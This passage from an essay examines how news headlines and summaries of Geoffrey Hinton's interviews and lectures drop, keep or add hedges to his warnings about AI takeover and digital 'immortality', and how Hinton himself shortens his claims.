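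A headline can also misrepresent a long interview by picking one subject from it. The *Guardian*'s headline for its October 2026 interview with Hinton, as quoted in reinheitsgebot's *AI Godfather* (2026), was about creating alien beings and being selfish enough to "choose humans". Common Dreams focused on his insult to the president in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* (2026), and Constantin's article presented the story as an answer to Huang. None of these headlines explains what makes the beings alien.

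观察者网 chose the oddest headline for its translation of the *Firing Line* interview, a remark that China understands AI much more deeply than the American government does. Its editors' introduction complained that people mostly meet Hinton's warnings in news stories, excerpts and short videos, and said they wanted to show how his ideas fit together. The interview covers loss of control, machine consciousness, ethics and competition between the United States and China.

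### Short versions that kept the argument

Hinton's point about pooling knowledge fits in one sentence. On a New Yorker podcast in November 2023, a month after *60 Minutes*, he said that AI systems could "communicate knowledge between one another much better than we can". This doesn't explain how, but listeners can learn from it that machines have an advantage besides being clever. Digitalrosh's *Two Paths to Intelligence* summarizes the Cambridge lecture in two paragraphs, which include the averaging of weight changes, the claim that backpropagation scales well, and the word "may". In University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton discusses the possible advantage of digital intelligence and also says, "Nobody really knows what's going to happen."

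Some headlines include hedges. TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off* opens with Hinton's own qualification, and Lofthouse's (2024) report on the Romanes Lecture for Oxford's alumni is titled *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT'S NOT A NEW IDEA*.

Another report on that lecture, by the University of Oxford, changed the tense of one of Hinton's claims, which distorts his argument more than any of the headlines do. Hinton had written in his abstracts that digital intelligences should be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and "did not evolve". The university reported him as saying that digital intelligence "does not evolve". This extends his claim about the past to the future, and contradicts the warning he gave in the same lecture about competition between superintelligences.

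### Losses by editors and by Hinton

The clearest example of an editor dropping a hedge is the description of GZERO Media's 2025 programme *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton*. Hinton had spoken of "a significant chance they'll take over". According to the description, he warns that AI will "eventually destroy humanity itself", which replaces a chance with a certainty and a takeover with extinction.

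The Channel 4 News headline *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) is no stronger than Hinton's own words. He also told the *Guardian*, without hedging, that "we'll see Chernobyl" this year or next. When Kennedy asked him about extinction, a much worse outcome, he said there was "a significant chance" and that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

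Kennedy takes a greater liberty when she places Hinton firmly in the "slow it down, fast" camp. Just before this, she quotes him asking whether someone should join a company that worries about safety or "just try and slow everything down anyway". He has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so she may well be right about his opinion, but his question doesn't establish it.

Some of Hinton's shortened claims are inaccurate before any editor touches them. Hinton himself uses the line about 10,000 people who all automatically know what one of them learns, and he himself uses the word "immortal". At Bristol he said that the connection strengths must be "stored somewhere", a condition that makes "immortal" accurate, but he often leaves it out when he speaks of building immortal beings. At Queen's, according to lecture notes from Stellar Moments, he followed his joke about churches and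 resurrection with "But we can only do it for digital things", and a clip that ended one sentence early would omit that limit.

Hinton has also improved one of his claims by shortening it. In the University of Bristol abstract, he replaced the remark about religion and war with a claim that immortality may give digital intelligences "a different outlook on life". The new claim is vaguer but much easier to defend.
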